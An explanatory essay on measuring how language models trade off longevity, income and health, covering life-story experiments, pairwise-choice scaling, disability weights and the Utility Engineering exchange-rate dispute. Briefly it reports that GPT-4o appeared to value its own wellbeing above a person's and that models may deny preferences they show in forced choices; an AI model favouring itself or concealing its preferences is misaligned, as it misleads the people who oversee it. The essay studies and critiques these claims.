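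Suppose people's own ratio is 2, an invented figure. Someone with a household income of $60,000 who expects to die at 75 would then give up about $1,600 a year to reach 76. The amount would be about $2,300 a year based on GPT-5.4's direct answers, and about $3,500 based on its reasoned answers.

For direct answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% below the human value to 91% above it. Abdel Haq and colleagues rightly conclude that these answers are consistent with people's trade-offs, but the answers are also consistent with a value nearly twice as high. For reasoned answers, the interval runs from 39% to 214% above the human value, which excludes the human value. Compared with people's, the value placed on avoiding hardship at work was 32% lower in direct answers and 75% higher in reasoned ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

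The rise from 44% to 126% comes mostly from income. When GPT-5.4 reasoned, its weight on longevity rose by only a tenth, but its weight on income fell by almost a third. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, which helps in predicting a choice, whereas weighing income against years may depend more on intuition. This is plausible but untested. The results for six other OpenAI models give it mixed support:

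| Model | Correlation with a person | Value of longevity, compared with people's | Value of avoiding hardship, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |
| o3 (reasoned) | 0.36 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | +44% | −32% |
| o4-mini (reasoned) | 0.30 | +21% | +65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | −51% | −45% |
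| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% |

In all three sets of reasoned answers, the models value both longevity and freedom from hardship more than people do. GPT-4o comes closest to people on longevity, but it is one of the weaker predictors and was the least consistent of the eight models when it saw a pair twice. The highest value of longevity in the table is eight times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on which model a researcher chooses.

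GPT-5.4 agrees more closely with people about the stories as a whole. After removing the effects of the random details, the researchers worked out how much income each of the 28 lives was worth, counting its family, career, hobbies and manner of death. People's values explained 84% of the variation in GPT-5.4's values when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned first. The slopes were 1.00 and 1.28, where a slope of 1 means that the model's values for the lives are as spread out as people's.

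### The missing comparison for health

A time trade-off depends on the value of health relative to years, but the human estimate for health is too imprecise for a reliable comparison with models. The standard error of the human coefficient for the good-health sentence is 1.37 times the coefficient, so people may have given the sentence no weight. GPT-5.4's coefficient was 4.69 times people's in direct answers and 3.59 times in reasoned ones. Because the human health coefficient could be zero, little can be concluded from the ratio of the health coefficient to the longevity coefficient, which was about 2.5 times as high for GPT-5.4's direct answers as for people's.

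The wording may explain the weak reaction. In Mia's story, the health information is a remark that she looked after herself on the road and was seldom ill. A person could easily miss this among several paragraphs about music and family, while a model may be less likely to miss it. The remark also describes nothing as serious as "severe pain, unable to walk". A better test would describe a health state in every story and vary its severity at random. The ratio of the health coefficient to the longevity coefficient would then measure the trade-off that health economists want.

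Nobody has run that test yet, so we can only estimate how much a mismatch like the one for income would matter. Suppose that people value years of life in proportion to their number and value a year in severe pain at 0.7 of a healthy year. If a model agrees about the pain but gives years 1.44 times as much weight, its time trade-off would give 0.7^(1/1.44) = 0.78. With a weight of 2.26, the figure from the reasoned answers, it would give 0.85. If the model also gave health extra weight, as the good-health coefficients hint, the result could just as well be too low instead of too high.

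The order of the stories also affects the choices. GPT-5.4's direct answers had a position bias about five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction. With reasoning, its bias was 1.7 times people's and in the same direction. Reasoning doesn't reliably fix this, since o4-mini's bias was almost as large as in GPT-5.4's direct answers. The researchers randomised the order and included it in the regression, so it shouldn't distort their estimates of the value of longevity.

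In a check on GPT-4o, swapping the order of the options changed the probability of a choice by about 11 percentage points when the model was at least 80% certain, and by about 28 points when it was less than 60% certain. Buchanan and Foster also found this order effect near indifference in choices between investments.

### Adding details about the person

The instructions told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American. For direct answers, they also supplied the start of the reply, "I prefer the life of the person in Option", so the model only had to add a letter. The results are therefore best read as predictions about Americans, and the model might choose differently for a stranger or without a persona.

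Predicting an individual American's answers was harder. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another run, they added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes. One asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 10, how well the statement "I would rather die than live with debilitating pain" described them. The average was 6.8 and the standard deviation 2.8, so people differ widely on an attitude that should strongly affect their time trade-offs.

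With all this information, the correlation between GPT-5.4's choices and the person's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct choices and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. The details changed what the model chose but didn't bring its choices closer to the person's overall. They also made its reasoned choices less consistent and its values for the 28 lives less accurate.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a similar failure with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models answered 15 attitude questions as 14,000 synthetic respondents based on real participants in the European Social Survey. The participants' own answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, but the models' answers varied along only about five, as if the models had applied a simple rule to a few personal details.

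Loss of variety can ruin an analysis even when individual answers look sensible. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), GPT-5.4's answers to questionnaires about work varied less than people's and leaned more towards agreement. The paper also used synthetic respondents to train a formula that predicts people's work performance from their attitudes and engagement. When trained on data from Mistral Large 3, the formula predicted real people's performance less accurately than assigning everyone the average would have.

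### Patients' choices

Examples of a person's earlier choices seem to help a model predict that person's other choices more than a description of the person does. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients, each with answers to 48 questions. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test with fewer examples, its accuracy was 53% after five answers and 64% after ten, with little improvement after that. It did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. The researchers consider its accuracy comparable to that of surrogates, the people who decide for patients who can't decide for themselves.

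The follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, is closer to a time trade-off. The 605 synthetic patients chose between kidneys that differed in years of regular function, years of low function and waiting time. GPT-4 predicted 75.5% of the choices after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0% after seeing five. Its average stated confidence was close to its accuracy, at 75.6 out of 100 with one example and roughly 79 with five. The confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap, so the benefit of the four extra examples is uncertain.

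In the kidney study, a statistical model generated the patients' answers, which may be more regular than a real person's. Both studies used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and current models may do better.

An accuracy of 70% or 80% also leaves the trade-off unknown. One predictor could put too much weight on survival and another too much on cost, and both could be right equally often. A researcher could estimate the trade-off from the data by fitting one choice model to the patients' answers and another to GPT-4's predictions, then comparing how many years with low kidney function are worth one year with regular function under each model.

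### High and low blood sugar

In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) looked for a trade-off within a medical judgement. They created profiles of imaginary people with type 1 diabetes and asked five commercial models which of two people had better blood sugar control. They used the answers to rank the profiles, then compared the ranking with the Glycemia Risk Index, a score that reflects experts' views. Newer models agreed with the index more closely than older ones.

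The index depends on how much time a person spends outside the target range. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index* gives the formula, with each item as a percentage of time and the total capped at 100:

GRI = 3.0 × (very low + 0.8 × low) + 1.6 × (very high + 0.5 × high)

Each percentage point of time with mildly low blood sugar adds 2.4 to the score, and each point with mildly high blood sugar adds 0.8, so the index counts one hour of mild lows as equal to three hours of mild highs. Suppose one person has mild lows 4% of the time and mild highs 20% of the time, while another has 1% and 29%. Both score 25.6. A model that weighted mild lows only twice as heavily as mild highs would rank the first person's results as better, yet its rankings would match the index's for most pairs in which one person is clearly doing better.

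When Chandak and colleagues made small changes to the profiles, some models weighed mild lows and mild highs differently from the index, even though the models' overall rankings agreed with it well. This matters because doctors and patients may have to choose between somewhat more lows and somewhat more highs when they adjust an insulin dose.

Whether the models were wrong is less clear. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, the index comes from 330 clinicians who ranked the glucose records of 225 adults, and researchers have yet to establish how well it predicts long-term complications. The clinicians also ranked the quality of glucose control, not how people with diabetes feel about highs and lows.

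### When a match is only a memory

A match with published utilities would be harder to interpret than a match with unpublished data. A model that had memorised the 20 numbers in the England value set could work out with only a subtraction that severe pain alone is worth 0.724, and then switch to the healthy life at about 7.2 years. Its time trade-off would match the English public's almost perfectly.

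*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) shows that the worry is realistic. It tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires and found that models could recall the questions accurately, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that has memorized a value set could similarly adjust its answers about health states to match those values.

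Researchers can test for recall directly. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model only a paper's reference and main claim and asked for the effect size. The study flagged a paper as possibly memorised if the model's answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. A similar test for health states would name a value set and a state and ask for the utility.

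Mild states are useless for testing whether a model can recite published values, because any sensible guess for 21111 will be close to England's 0.942. States near the bottom of the scale are better, because their values differ between countries. The researcher still needs to know how often a guess would match by luck, and could estimate this by asking the model about a value set that hasn't been published yet. A model that fails the test may still be influenced by published values it can't recite.

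New value sets offer another check. A researcher could ask a model trained before the new UK values became public to predict the choices of UK adults, since its training data can't have included those values. The worst state alone would be a poor test. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* puts it at −0.567, very close to the −0.594 in the UK set for the older three-level questionnaire, so a model could come close by repeating the old number. The new set gives more weight to anxiety, depression and usual activities, so a model that relied on the old values should make errors on those dimensions.

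The life-story experiment has the strongest protection, among the studies described here, against the model already knowing the human results. A research assistant wrote the stories by early November 2022, and those results were still unpublished when GPT-5.4 made its choices. A seminar abstract, *Living Large or Long?* (Luttmer, 2024), had outlined the method, and a public registry listed the survey as *Living Large or Long* (2025) in March 2025, but neither gave the results.

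Although GPT-5.4 had never seen the new survey, related research could have influenced its choices. Luttmer notes that economists usually estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay people receive for taking small risks of death, and GPT-5.4 may have read many such estimates. Success with life stories also may not carry over to health states. *Valuing Time in Silicon* makes a similar point about travel, noting that models that behave like people in psychology experiments don't necessarily make realistic decisions about time and cost.

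Invented health states would help with both problems. A researcher could describe a condition that no value set covers, such as losing all feeling in both hands for two days of every week, and have people value it in a new survey, keeping the results offline until the model has answered. The researcher would also test the model on EQ-5D states that people consider about as bad. If the model matches people on the EQ-5D states but not on the invented ones, the most likely explanation is that it memorized the published values. If it does equally well on both, it has at least learned something that applies beyond the published tables. That may be enough for a health service that only wants a first estimate for a rare disease.

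Each survey can provide this protection only until its results come out. The life-story paper appeared in May 2026, so anyone who repeats the experiment with a model trained after that date will need new stories and new respondents.

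## Can severity be measured from pairwise choices alone?

Pairwise choices can show which of two illnesses a respondent considers worse and, with some assumptions, roughly how far apart several illnesses are. But they can't place any illness between full health and death without at least a few questions that trade illness against death, such as a standard gamble. Researchers have nevertheless used pairwise choices to work out how language models trade one group's lives against another's. The resulting exchange rates are much less stable than the rankings they are based on.

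Pairwise comparison is popular because the questions are easy. Respondents only say which of two conditions is worse, without having to consider probabilities or how many years of life they would give up. A statistical model then turns thousands of these answers into one score per condition.

### From choice shares to scores

The scores usually come from a random utility model, which explains choices by a score for each option plus noise. In the best-known version, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, outcome x has an average score of μ(x) and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ(x), so

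P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same but uses a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

Suppose a language model compares ten years each of total deafness, severe pain and extreme anxiety. It chooses deafness over pain in 84% of calls and pain over anxiety in 69%. If all three outcomes are equally noisy and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, these shares correspond to gaps of 1.0 and 0.5. Setting anxiety at 0 puts pain at 0.5 and deafness at 1.5.

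The third pair tests the fit. The scores for deafness and anxiety differ by 1.5, so the language model should choose deafness in 93% of calls. If it does so in only 75%, the three scores don't fit its choices.

### What the scores leave out

Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But it does change the ratios. Deafness scores three times as high as pain before the addition (1.5 against 0.5) and only about 1.1 times as high after it (11.5 against 10.5). "Twice as bad" therefore has no meaning until the scale has a fixed zero. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying all the scores and all the noise by three leaves the predictions unchanged.

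Neither change affects the ratio of two gaps. In the example, deafness and pain are still twice as far apart as pain and anxiety. But the ratio does depend on the assumed shape of the noise. If choices split 99 to 1 for one pair and 84 to 16 for another, the first gap is 2.3 times the second under Thurstone's model and 2.8 times under Bradley–Terry.

A bigger problem is that the gaps measure how reliably a respondent tells two outcomes apart, not how much the difference matters. In the England value set, for example, going from moderate to severe pain lowers utility about nine times as much as going from slight to moderate pain. A competent model should pick the milder pain nearly every time in both pairs, so these choices can't show that one step is much larger than the other. Comparisons with other illnesses help, because a model's choices between moderate pain and mild depression may vary.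 A good study therefore needs many pairs in which neither state is plainly better.

For the same reason, adding "full health" and "dead" to the list doesn't solve the problem. Full health would win almost every comparison, which shows that it belongs at the top but not how far above the rest.

### Tying the scores to death

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. It uses *disability weights*, which run in the opposite direction to utilities, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death. For the 2010 study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. A Thurstone-type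 model fitted to 379,492 answers gave relative positions for 220 health states.

To relate these positions to death, one version of the online survey included *population health equivalence* questions about 30 of the states. Respondents chose which of two health programmes does more good overall, one that prevents deaths or one that prevents an illness. If preventing 4,000 cases of a lifelong illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the illness has a weight of 1,000/4,000 = 0.25.

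The older weights, from 1996, relied partly on judgements by a small group of health professionals. They used a similar method called the *person trade-off*, which presents the comparison as a decision about resources. Asking about resources brings in views about fairness, because someone might think preventing the 4,000 illnesses does more good and still want to fund the programme that saves lives.

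Salomon and colleagues used the 30 anchored states to convert every position into a weight. They fitted a straight line relating the positions to the log-odds of the weights, which keeps every weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that, for the three illnesses above, equivalence questions give deafness a weight of 0.10 and extreme anxiety 0.45. The log-odds are −2.20 and −0.20. Pain lies two thirds of the way from deafness to anxiety, so its log-odds are −0.87 and its weight is 0.30. If the equivalence questions had given anxiety a weight of 0.60, the same pairwise choices would have put pain at 0.39.

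The relative positions were similar across very different populations. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The link to death has weaker support, because it comes entirely from the online survey, in which 93% of participants had higher education. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from four European countries. A separate analysis suggested that the Europeans' answers to the equivalence questions weren't valid, so the updated weights reused the 2010 anchors.

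The weights from pairwise questions also depend on how the questions describe an illness. The 2010 description of complete hearing loss left out the social effects, and the condition's weight was 0.033. When the update mentioned difficulties in communicating and relating to other people, the weight rose to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. Individual answers were noisy too. Of 7,810 people who saw the same pair at the start and end of the survey, 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

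The results also depend on the word "healthier". The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 in the older figures to about 0.01 in 2010. Infertility can cause great unhappiness without making a person less healthy in the everyday sense, and Salomon and colleagues set out to measure loss of health, not loss of wellbeing. Asking a language model which of two people is healthier would therefore produce a different scale from asking which life it would choose.

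### Five hundred outcomes and 23 models

The best-known use of the method on language models has no equivalent of the anchoring step. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 18 open and five proprietary models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The researchers usually asked about each pair ten times, used both orders and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. To choose the next pairs, they used a procedure that favoured outcomes with similar scores and few comparisons so far.

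More capable models gave more coherent answers. The chance of a circular preference among three random outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models. The fitted scores also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the scores behave like expected utilities. They had models compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and checked whether each lottery's score matched the average score of its prizes. The match was closer in more capable models, including when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

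The lottery test is the best evidence that the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. Thurstone's model gets its unit from noise, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory gets its unit from gambles, and the two need not agree. If they do, a gap twice as large is worth twice the risk. The test doesn't supply a zero, though, because adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the agreement. We also can't infer much about gambles between full health and death from an average error over varied outcomes.

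### From two curves to an exchange rate

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues included outcomes such as different numbers of people from one country being saved from terminal illness. They then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N₁ lives from one country are as good as N₂ from another when the two curves have the same height:

a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂, so N₂ = exp((a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ − b₂)/a₂)

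If both countries have the same slope a, this simplifies to N₂/N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). No zero is needed, because the exchange rate depends only on the difference between b₁ and b₂. But the formula divides that difference by a and exponentiates the result, which can turn a small error into a large one. The table shows invented values for Japan and the United States. The second column assumes that the combined noise is 1.

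| Difference in b | Choices of the Japanese lives, at equal numbers | Slope a | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 64% | 0.20 | 6 |
| 0.46 | 68% | 0.20 | 10 |
| 0.56 | 71% | 0.20 | 16 |
| 0.46 | 68% | 0.15 | 21 |
| 0.46 | 68% | 0.25 | 6 |

A model that chose the Japanese lives in 68% of calls would have an exchange rate of ten to one, even though it would choose the American lives about a third of the time. If the true share were 64% or 71%, the rate would be 6 to one or 16 to one. Mazeika and colleagues left out any group whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, but a curve at that limit misses its points by about 0.22. With a slope of 0.2, an error that large in b would change the rate by a factor of three. Most of their curves probably fit better than this, and fitting several points reduces the error in b.

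Unequal slopes are also a problem, because they make the rate depend on the number of lives. If b differs by 0.46 and the slopes are 0.20 for Japan and 0.22 for the United States, one Japanese life is equivalent to 8.1 American lives, but a thousand Japanese lives are equivalent to only 4,300 American lives, or 4.3 each.

The logarithm also makes the rates easy to misread. On these curves, an additional life adds a/N, so if the slopes are equal, saving an eleventh American adds as much as saving an eleventh Japanese person. The tenfold difference comes entirely from b, the value of saving the first person. Because the curves are logarithmic, saving 1,000 people instead of 100 also adds only as much as saving ten instead of one, which few people would accept as a policy for allocating health care.

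Mazeika and colleagues also fitted curves to QALYs given to different individuals, and reported that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These figures can't show how bad the model considers any illness, because a QALY already accounts for the illness's severity. The claim that GPT-4o favors itself is also uncertain. In a smaller experiment, a critic found that GPT-4o mini valued QALYs for "you" much more than QALYs for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The model may not have taken "you" to mean an AI.

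### The dispute over GPT-4o

In the most widely discussed result, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same critic reran the published code with the original prompt and got 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. The original prompt stated only who would be saved. A second version also stated who would die, so the model chose between saving 600 people from one group while 500 from another die, and saving the 500 while the 600 die.

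| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original prompt | Prompt that also states the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Value of a Nigerian life (Japanese life = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Value of a Muslim life (atheist life = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of these groups stayed the same, but the differences shrank. The critic argued that this was because the original prompt reads like a question about which news would be more welcome. News that someone has recovered also reveals that they were ill. For example, news that an American has survived malaria might be bad on balance, because it suggests an outbreak where malaria is rare. Someone could therefore prefer to hear about a Nigerian survivor without valuing Nigerian lives more.

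*Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world implied by news, so a prompt that makes the options exclusive describes different states and could reasonably produce different scores. The author also argued that terminal illness exists everywhere, unlike malaria, and that adding "who would otherwise die" had little effect on the results. The first argument is a fair defence of the statistics, but it weakens the headline claim, because if the scores are about news, they don't show how many American lives the model would give up in a decision.

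The paper's robustness checks can't settle this. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, spelling, option labels and phrasing of the question, and found high correlations between the resulting scores. But the exchange rates depend on small differences between countries, which can change a lot even when the correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes stays high.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the effect of forcing a choice. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same countries on two rating scales, one with four points and one that added a neutral midpoint, "No preference". They covered every pair of the 11 countries in both directions and repeated each comparison three times. On the four-point scale, the model favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons, so every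 country had the same score.

The two experiments don't measure quite the same thing, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and fitted no curves. Their result could also mean that GPT-4o has no preference between the countries and that the forced choices reflect something trivial about the words. Or GPT-4o may weakly favour some countries but have learned in training to declare all lives equal whenever that answer is available. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated this second explanation, noting that a model may deny such preferences if asked outright.

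They also argue that forced choice already lets a model express indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a habit of always answering "A" into an even split. This averaging improved the fit across many models, which is good evidence that the habit often appears when options are close in value. Indifference can't fully explain the results for countries, though, because a model that was simply indifferent would have shown no hierarchy among them.

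A more direct test would ask GPT-4o to choose between saving one Japanese life and saving ten American lives, with a neutral reply allowed. If its exchange rate is ten to one, the model should be indifferent between the options, whereas a model that values all lives equally should save the ten. A researcher could test health states the same way, by deriving an exchange rate from fitted curves and then offering the two supposedly equal options.

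Letting models reason before answering also brings the exchange rates much closer to one, according to the first author, who conceded that the models have no single utility function. The original rates may still describe quick answers, which some applications will use to save time or money, but they are a poor guide to decisions that a model reasons through.

In October 2025, a rerun with a similar method found that large differences persisted in many newer models. GPT-5's fitted values were nearly equal for most racial groups, but its value for white people was about a twentieth of the others. Grok 4 Fast's values were nearly equal across both race and sex. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first in a list of immigration groups and "illegal aliens" second to last. The two terms describe largely the same people, so the scores seem to reflect the connotations of the words more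 than the value placed on anyone's life. Health states may have the same problem, since "wheelchair user" and "confined to a wheelchair" can describe the same person.

### When one ordering is not enough

All these fits assume that a model has one underlying ordering and that contradictions are noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items in pairs, choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. They saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

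The test relies on a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model chooses A over B in 84% of calls and B over C in 69%, it should choose A over C in at least 84%. Any statistical model with one score per item and equally distributed noise satisfies this condition, whatever the shape of the noise. In nearly every combination of language model and task, the violations were larger than such a statistical model could explain, and they remained when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each wording and order separately. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

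This is weaker evidence against *Utility Engineering* than it may seem, because Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own amount of noise, and Thurstone's model can then violate strong stochastic transitivity. But the model can't produce a true circle like the one with the athlete, so circles are the more serious problem. Mazeika and colleagues found few circles in large models, but many of their 500 outcomes were easy to tell apart. Fifty potential victims are much harder to tell apart, as many health states would be.

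Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several orderings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses one of these orderings a third of the time each, from best to worst:

- deafness, pain, anxiety
- pain, anxiety, deafness
- anxiety, deafness, pain

It then chooses deafness over pain, pain over anxiety and anxiety over deafness, each in two thirds of calls. In the full model, ordering k applies with probability π(k). The model then chooses at random with probability α(k) and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry scores θ:

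P(i preferred to j) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(θ(i,k) − θ(j,k))))]

This mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 2 when two orderings have equal weight and about 1.4 when one of them has 90% of the weight.

| Respondent | Whom to sacrifice | Larger city |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 |
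| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| People | 2.57 | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results for cities suggest that not every ordering is a separate set of values. OLMo 3 needed nearly five orderings for a question with one correct answer, which more likely reflects patchy knowledge than separate sets of values. The highest counts are also the least certain, because in tests with artificial data the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. The fit for Qwen 2.5 on the sacrifice task also failed standard convergence checks.

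Chawla and colleagues mention that correlated noise and comparisons along several dimensions could also cause circles. The second is especially plausible for health, because a respondent might focus on pain in one pair and on mobility in the next.

A standard gamble could help to detect a mixture. Suppose a model values severe pain at 0.6 in half its calls and at 0.9 in the other half. As the chance of full health rises, the share of calls in which the model chooses the gamble should climb to about one half near 0.6, stay there, and climb again near 0.9. A single logistic curve would put the utility at about 0.75, which matches neither value, so the researcher should check the data for a flat stretch before reporting the curve's midpoint.

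### Adding anchors for a model

A researcher could follow the Global Burden of Disease study and combine many pairwise choices with a few anchors. For the 102 states in the UK valuation study, comparing each state with 20 others would take 1,020 pairs, or 4,080 calls at four calls per pair. Standard gambles for 15 of the states would add 1,500 calls. The researcher could use ten of the 15 to fit the line and the other five to check whether the line predicts their utilities.

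That is 5,580 calls, compared with 10,200 for a standard gamble on every state. The reduction is modest, and comparing all 5,151 pairs twice would eliminate it. Pairwise questions make most sense for people, who find them easier and can answer only a limited number of questions. For a model, their main advantage is that a question about two illnesses needn't mention death, so the model may refuse less often.

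## What would the number be a measurement of?

Suppose a model's choices give ten years of severe pain a utility of 0.4. The number could reflect a preference that guides what the model does, a prediction of what people would choose, a moral judgment, or just the way the researcher asked the question, and none of these implies that the model feels anything. In related experiments, scores like this predict a model's choices in similar questions fairly well but not how hard it works, and a model's own account of its trade-offs often doesn't match its decisions.

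### Whether people have the values that surveys record

The same doubt arises about people. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked what people bring to a survey on a topic they have hardly thought about. One view is that they already have an answer to any clearly worded question, so contradictory answers must come from bad questions. The opposite view is that they have only a few basic values, such as wanting to avoid suffering, and must work out what these imply for an unfamiliar choice. Fischhoff also described intermediate positions, in which people have stable but incomplete views.

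These views call for different interviews. If people already have answers, the interviewer should ask a neutral question and otherwise not intervene. If they have to work their answers out, they need time, several ways of looking at the choice and a chance to change their minds. EuroQol interviews give some of this help by letting people review their answers and withdraw some. People who withdraw answers may be working out their values during the interview or correcting simple mistakes.

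Slovic and Lichtenstein came to believe that people often construct a preference while answering. The student who chose one bet and bid more for the other may have had no ranking of the two before the interview. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated the disagreement with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, one calls them as they are, and the third, whose view resembles Slovic and Lichtenstein's, says they are nothing until he calls them.

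A constructed preference need not be arbitrary. Someone who has never thought about using a wheelchair may still have firm views about independence and pain, and could use them to reach much the same answer in a standard gamble and a time trade-off. Constructed preferences are more worrying when the answer depends mostly on the method.

In *Valuing Health* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferring something doesn't make it good for you, an objection that applies even to people with firm preferences. He says preferences are at best evidence of what is good for people, and only when those people are well informed and thinking about their own interests. Respondents in valuation surveys mostly imagine illnesses they have never had, and in the Rotterdam trial they typically spent about a minute on each. Hausman would rather base health policy on how much a condition makes people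 suffer and how far it limits what they can do.

A health service has good reason to survey the public, because its patients and taxpayers should have a say in what it pays for, even if their judgments are imperfect. A language model is neither a patient nor a taxpayer, so there would need to be some other reason to consider its utilities, such as that they are accurate predictions, are well reasoned, or describe what the model will do when it handles real cases.

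### A summary of choices or a measure of welfare

The word "utility" causes part of the confusion. In decision theory, a utility summarises a person's choices. If those choices obey the four axioms, we can describe the person as if they were maximising some quantity, without assuming that the quantity exists in their head. In everyday use, "utility" suggests welfare, meaning how well someone's life goes for them.

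A number that accurately summarises someone's choices about a health state can be a poor measure of how bad that state is for them. Suppose Nora refuses any treatment for severe pain that carries even a tiny risk of death, because her children depend on her. Her standard gamble then gives severe pain a utility of 1, the same as full health. This correctly summarises her choices about the treatment, but her pain is still severe. Her answer reflects her children's welfare as well as her own.

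A further question is what produces a model's choices. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, draws on work by Sripada to separate numbers that merely reflect a chooser's preferences from an internal quantity that generates them. A Thurstone fit supplies only the numbers. Finding the internal quantity means looking inside the model, and Williams considers an experiment by Gilg and colleagues (2026) the strongest evidence of such a quantity so far. They fitted scores to a model's choices between tasks and found a pattern of internal activity that tracked the scores. Artificially strengthening the pattern could make Gemma 3 (27B) choose tasks it would otherwise have turned down. But removing the pattern left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and the same manipulation had no effect on a larger Qwen model. The pattern is therefore probably only part of what produces the choices.

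Even if we fully understood that mechanism, the utility would not measure the model's welfare. When a model chooses between severe pain and a risk of death for a stranger, the only welfare mentioned is the stranger's.

### Four readings of 0.4

If severe pain has a utility of 0.4, preventing a year of it is worth 0.6 of a healthy year. How we interpret that utility changes what else we expect the model to do.

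| What the 0.4 reflects | What we should then see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A preference that guides conduct | When the model acts, it treats preventing ten months of severe pain as worth about six months of healthy life | Its actions imply a very different trade, or don't depend on how bad the pain is |
| A prediction of human valuations | The number moves when the model learns how people answered | The number stays at 0.4 after the model learns that people say 0.7 |
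| A moral judgment | The number follows from reasons the model gives, and applies to anyone in the same position | The number changes with the patient's nationality, or the model abandons it on reflection |
| An answer built by the question | The number moves with the wording, order or unit, though the outcomes stay the same | Methods with little in common lead to the same number |

A model can be predicting people's answers even if its predictions are inaccurate. The England value set puts severe pain alone at 0.724, so 0.4 would be a poor prediction about the English public, but the model could still be making one. A better test than accuracy would be to describe an invented illness, measure the model's utility for it, and then repeat the grid with a made-up survey result in the prompt. If the model's choices move all the way to the survey's figure, it is probably predicting people's answers.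 A partial move would be ambiguous, because a model making a moral judgment might also give people's views some weight.

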